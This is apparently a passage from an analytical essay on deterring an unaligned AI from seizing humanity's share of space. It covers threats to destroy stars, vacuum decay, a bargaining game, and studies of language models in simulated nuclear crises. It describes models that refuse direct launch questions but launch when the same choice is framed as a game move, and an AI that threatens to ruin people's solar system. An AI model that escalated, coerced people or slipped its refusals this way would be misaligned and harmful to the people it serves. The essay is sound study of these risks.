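The amount the owner would have to destroy is harder to estimate. If an invasion uses up 10% of what a system is worth, the invader still profits unless the owner destroys more than 90%. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), braking greatly increases the resources an invasion needs. On Sandberg's figures, delivering one tonne at 87% of the speed of light and stopping it takes about 7.5 tonnes of matter and energy, even with a perfect rocket, compared with two tonnes for a missile that doesn't stop.

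But the Sun weighs 2 × 10²⁷ tonnes. An invasion force of a billion tonnes would use up about four quintillionths of that, so the owner would have to burn practically everything to make the invasion not worth launching. Scorched earth therefore works best alongside strong defenses, which force an invader to send far more.

A star is also hard to destroy quickly. The Sun's entire energy output could pull the Earth apart in about a week, but would take tens of millions of years to lift the Sun's own matter out of its gravity. In the imagined war with Andromeda, defenders get about 250,000 years' warning of a projectile travelling at 90% of light speed. A civilization that relied on starlight could remove less than 1% of its star in that time, and a patient invader could gather the scattered matter afterward. Sandberg avoids this problem by assuming that mature civilizations can convert mass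 into energy freely, which nobody knows how to do.

The threat's main limitation in bargaining is that people can destroy only the resources they hold. Before anyone settles space, that is at most one solar system out of 10²² stars, and the loss would hardly matter to an AI. The threat becomes useful once people have settled many stars. Suppose people have settled 70% of the stars and the AI 30%, and the AI has a 60% chance of winning a war in which the victor takes everything that is left. The AI keeps the peace if it thinks people are at least 71% likely to destroy all their systems before losing them. The threat could therefore help protect a division of the stars, but it does little to bring one about.

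### Wrecking what nobody holds

To deter an AI before anyone had settled other star systems, people would need a way to ruin places they had never visited. Jordan Stone's essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* describes dangers that might destroy a galaxy-wide civilization, including hostile self-replicating machines, strange matter (a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact) and vacuum decay. Stone also worries about ideas so harmful that they ruin any society they reach, and about faster-than-light travel, which would let an attacker strike without warning.

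Stone acknowledges that most of this is speculation. Stone guesses that at least half of such dangers remain undiscovered, and puts the chance that any of them are real and could destroy a galactic civilization at 20% to 70%, depending on the day.

Vacuum decay is the most extreme case. It would be possible only if empty space is not in its most stable state. If a small region dropped into a more stable state, the change would spread at close to the speed of light and alter the laws of physics wherever it went. The measured masses of two particles, the Higgs boson and the top quark, suggest that space might be unstable in this way, but this inference assumes that there is no unknown physics at energies far beyond those reached in experiments. Nobody has observed vacuum decay or knows whether any technology could cause it. Today, a threat to use it would be a bluff, and an AI that understood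 physics better than people did would probably recognize that.

A commenter on Stone's essay argued that galaxy-wide destruction is possible only if current physics is deeply wrong. On this view, a civilization that had surrounded even one star with collectors would be almost impossible to wipe out by any known means. The commenter thought interstellar travel carries "unacknowledged tail risks" but probably doesn't doom anyone.

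Self-replicating machines need no new physics, and Stone thinks it 75% likely that they could end a galactic civilization. Another reader doubted this, and Stone agrees that they may be easy to defend against unless they have had time to multiply in empty space. But people would have to release them in empty space to ruin stars that nobody holds. Nobody could count on recalling the machines, and they might not stop at the AI's share of space.

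The earlier a spreading catastrophe starts, the more of the AI's potential resources it would destroy. A comment under the same essay suggests that probes flying apart at close to the speed of light could escape, so most, but not all, of the future's value might be lost. But a disaster spreading at the speed of light would catch probes that had only a short head start. Only the expansion of the universe could keep them out of its reach. If the disaster began a billion years after the probes left, roughly 15% of the volume they could settle would be safe. If it began within the first few thousand years, it would reach every probe traveling at 99% of light speed, and everybody at home.

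Defense dominance doesn't protect against this kind of ruin, because stars could be nearly impossible to steal and still easy to destroy. In the discussion of Carlsmith's talk, one participant found it contradictory to believe both in vacuum decay and in an advantage for defenders. Another replied that defense dominance is about who ends up with the resources, and after vacuum decay nobody has them.

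If the resources of space can be destroyed, dividing the stars with an unaligned AI becomes more dangerous. Stone's main argument is that small risks add up when many independent groups can each cause a catastrophe. If 100,000 civilizations each have a one-in-a-million chance per century of causing one, the chance that at least one does is about 10% per century and 63% over a thousand years. A treaty that gave an unaligned AI 30% of the stars would add its colonies to the groups that could cause a catastrophe, by accident or on purpose.

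### The button game

The possibility of ruin can change a bargain even if nobody causes that ruin. Wei Dai illustrated this with a game between two players, A and B, of whom at most one can win. A values its own victory at 3 and B's at 2, while B values its own victory at 3 and A's at 0. If both lose, each gets 0.

A moves first and has a button. Pressing it ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. A can also surrender, which gives B the win, or pass the button to B. B then has the same choices, and pressing the button gives B a 60% chance of winning. If both players pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

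To solve the game, start with B's decision and work backward.

| Decision | Value of pressing | Value of passing | Value of surrendering |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's, if A has passed | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 0 |
| A's, at the start | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, because B then presses | 2 |

B would press if it got the chance. A foresees this and surrenders, because surrendering gives it 2, which is better than 1.8 or 1.2. Nobody takes a risk and nothing is destroyed, but B wins completely because it minds ruin less than A does.

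Dai concluded that the more altruistic side can't copy some of its rival's strategies, such as threatening mutual destruction. Making that threat would put at risk both its own victory and its rival's, and the altruistic side values both. Strategy-stealing fails here because the game isn't unit-sum, which is also why it fails in Christiano's example of a minority that threatens to destroy the world.

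A surrenders only because it values B's victory at two thirds of its own, which is more than the button's 60% chance of success. If A valued B's victory at 1.7 instead of 2, it would press the button. If B moved first, it would press immediately, because pressing gives it an expected 1.8, while passing would lead A to pass as well and leave B with 1.5. Both players would then face a 40% chance of ruin, and A would expect only 1.2, compared with the 2 it gets when it moves first and can concede.

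The game probably fits two groups of people racing to build powerful AI better than it fits people facing an unaligned AI. Few people would value the victory of an AI with alien goals two thirds as much as their own. If A placed no value on B's victory, A would press the button as readily as B.

Greenblatt replied that if people had almost completely solved alignment, the contest would be close to unit-sum for those who care mainly about long-run resources, with a few exceptions such as vacuum decay. He also expected negotiation to be fairly easy. Dai answered that negotiation is easy in the button game too, and the cautious player still loses. One participant defended strategy-stealing as a useful starting point, because people who mention it usually want to know where it fails and by how much. Another complained that people often cite it as if it were a proven result, although even Christiano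 was hesitant in his original post.

Dai is right that an efficient deal can still be bad for the more careful side. Greenblatt's point concerns how much of the long-run future anyone could ruin, and the physics that determines this is unsettled.

### Who has less to lose

People may have less to lose than the AI from the destruction of space resources. Suppose again that they place 0.9 of the total value on a safe solar system and 0.1 on their share of the rest of the cosmos, while the AI values only its share. If half the cosmos were destroyed, people would lose at most 0.05, and that much only if all of it would have been theirs. An AI with linear preferences would lose up to 0.5, though a satiable one would lose almost nothing. People would therefore lose less than a linear AI would by carrying out a threat of this kind.

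The threat is therefore most believable from people who care least about space beyond the solar system. Those who hope for a vast human future would find this most painful to do. People who placed 0.9 of the value on the cosmos and 0.1 on the solar system would lose up to 0.45 by carrying out the threat, almost as much as the AI. If people who each cared a little about distant galaxies had agreed to pool their efforts to settle them, the threat would also be less believable from the group than from any one member.

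But people who care little about the stars also gain little from threatening to destroy them. Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of winning a conflict, so without a threat it demands 60% of the stars. Peace on those terms is worth 0.94 to people who give the cosmos a weight of 0.1. A threat that lowered the AI's demand to 30% would raise this only to 0.97. For people who give the cosmos a weight of 0.9, the same threat would raise the value of peace from 0.46 to 0.73.

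If the AI is almost certain to win, a threat becomes more important to people who mainly want to be left alone. With p close to 1, the deterrence condition requires the AI's share to be at least 1 − rd, so even a very generous offer needs some threat behind it, though the threat can be small. If people offer the AI 99% of the stars, it will keep the peace as long as it sees a one-in-fifty chance that they would ruin half of them if it broke the peace. People would still have 0.901 of everything they value. If they insisted on keeping 70% of the stars, rd would have to be 0.7.

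This assumes that people can ruin distant stars without ruining their own. Vacuum decay would destroy the solar system too, so people would lose everything they value. They might still threaten it as a last resort if an AI had already taken the solar system, since they would have little left to protect. Until then, the AI would have good reason to doubt that they would carry out the threat.

### Counter-threats, mistakes and refusals

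The AI can make threats too, and it has a better target.

| What is destroyed | Loss to people | Loss to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Half the stars beyond the solar system | up to 0.05 | up to 0.5 |
| The solar system | 0.9 | almost nothing |
| Everything | everything | everything |

If the solar system were ruined, the AI would lose about one star in 10²², while people would lose nearly everything they care about. Each side could therefore threaten to destroy what the other values most, somewhat as nuclear powers do, but the AI would lose far less by carrying out its threat. People would have less to lose if they moved some of what they value to other stars. If half of it were safe there, the AI's threat would put 0.45 at risk instead of 0.9.

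If people bargained through AI agents, the outcome would also depend on how those agents respond to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes tests of models in ordinary business disputes, such as an airport official negotiating landing fees with an airline. Some models never gave in to threats and others gave in even to pointless ones, and both habits are unsafe when a threat may be real.

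The paper proposes a surrogate goal as a remedy, meaning an extra goal that draws threats away from what really matters. For example, an agent might learn to treat a threat to burn some money exactly as it would treat a threat to hurt the person it represents. If somebody carries out the threat, only the money is lost. If an AI adopted a surrogate goal to protect its galaxies, people could threaten something harmless instead, and nobody would have to ruin a star to carry out a threat. But people would have to be sure the AI really cared about the surrogate goal, and it could easily pretend to.

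People can call off a blockade or recall a fleet, but they can't restore a galaxy ruined by mistake. The most believable threats are also the hardest to stop. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* cites experiments suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they leave people less control.

A device for ruining stars would also have to stay armed for as long as the AI might break the agreement. If it had a one-in-10,000 chance of going off by accident each year, the cumulative risk would reach 20% after about 2,200 years and 63% after 10,000 years. In the earlier example, 20% was the point at which the threat had to cover the entire prize. To keep the cumulative risk below 1% for a million years, the yearly chance of an accident would have to be about one in 100 million. The device would also have to resist deception, since anyone who wanted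 the stars ruined could try to fake an attack.

Finally, an aligned AI in charge of the threat might refuse to carry it out. Once the unaligned AI has attacked, destroying galaxies would do enormous damage and come too late to deter the attack. An AI that cares about good outcomes would then have a strong reason to refuse, and an unaligned AI that knows this will not take the threat seriously. People could instead build a machine that follows its instructions without weighing the results, but a machine that would destroy galaxies on command would itself be a serious danger.

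Current models give little assurance in either direction. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which two fictional countries compete for a resource and only one has nuclear weapons. In each round, both choose a level of pressure from 0 to 10, and a launch at level 10 destroys the opponent and wins the game. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch, but all nine played when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game. By round 10, the versions differed only in the language of the prompt. Willingness to launch varied sharply between models, and for Anthropic's Claude models it also varied with the language. If the decision to ruin a galaxy depended on something as irrelevant as the prompt's language, neither side could estimate r confidently.

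### Threats in simulated crises

Nobody has tested how an AI responds to a threat to destroy the resources of space, but researchers have put language models into simulated nuclear crises and recorded the effects of threats. The most detailed of these studies, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

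In each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then chose what they would actually do. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither saw the other's choice until both had decided, but each could see from the record how often its opponent had done what it announced.

Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the opponent de-escalated in the next turn after only 77 of them (27%). Opponents de-escalated about as often (25%) after the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from alerts to strikes. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose any of them during the tournament. The mildest option any model chose was to return to the original positions, which accounted for 6.9% of all choices.

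These figures are weaker evidence against deterrence than they appear. A threat meant to prevent an attack succeeds if the opponent doesn't escalate, but Payne's count groups opponents who held steady with those who escalated. The figures also lack a comparison with similar turns in which nobody made a threat, so a 27% rate of de-escalation could be higher or lower than usual. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats, so the total mostly describes responses to one model.

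The rules of Payne's game also discouraged concessions. In each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two choices. A model that backed down could expect to lose territory and got nothing in return. A bargain over space would offer the AI a share for keeping the peace, but the game offered no such reward. Payne still found it puzzling that models facing defeat never tried even a symbolic concession.

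The results on credibility are more relevant to threats to ruin stars. GPT-5.2 made about seven times as many threats as Claude but often acted more mildly than it had announced. Its opponents learned to discount what it said, and in games without a deadline it lost all four of its matches against the other models. Payne reports that the few threats that did deter came from models that had already shown they would follow through. People could show the same only if they could do limited damage, for example by ruining one uninhabited system, and nobody can demonstrate vacuum decay on a small scale.

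Credible threats didn't guarantee peace either, because the outcome also depended on what each player expected the other to do. Two copies of Claude took each other's threats seriously but used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and finished their game by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling.

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games, but in all eight of its games with a deadline, six of which it won. An AI that has behaved cautiously for years might therefore act very differently when it believes it has one last chance to launch.

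Accidents added to the danger in Payne's simulation, which occasionally replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one and told only the side that had made the move. Such accidents occurred in 86% of games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had raised a slightly less extreme choice to the maximum. In a standoff over space, one such accident could permanently destroy the resources at stake.

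Other simulations suggest that whether AI models escalate depends heavily on the goals researchers give them. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, and let the AI players set their own objectives. The players avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. In a second version, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

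They ran each version only a few times. Their game also let players write their own moves, while Payne's had them choose from a list, so they can't say which change mattered. But the third version, in which restraint failed, is the closest to the situation in question, because an unaligned AI would have its own objective from the start.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports a similar effect of pressure in a simulated dispute between allies over Greenland. All eight models, from American, European and Chinese developers, escalated more often when the prompt primed them for coercion. Escalation meant military posturing, economic pressure, harsher rhetoric or leaving the alliance, all much milder than nuclear war.

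*Position* (Matlin, 2026) argues that open-ended wargames played by language models can expose failures but can't show that a system is safe to rely on. One reason is that a model's words may determine both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. That problem is smaller in Payne's game, where fixed rules decide the outcome of each turn. But none of the models in these crises had anything real to lose, and all played characters someone else had written.
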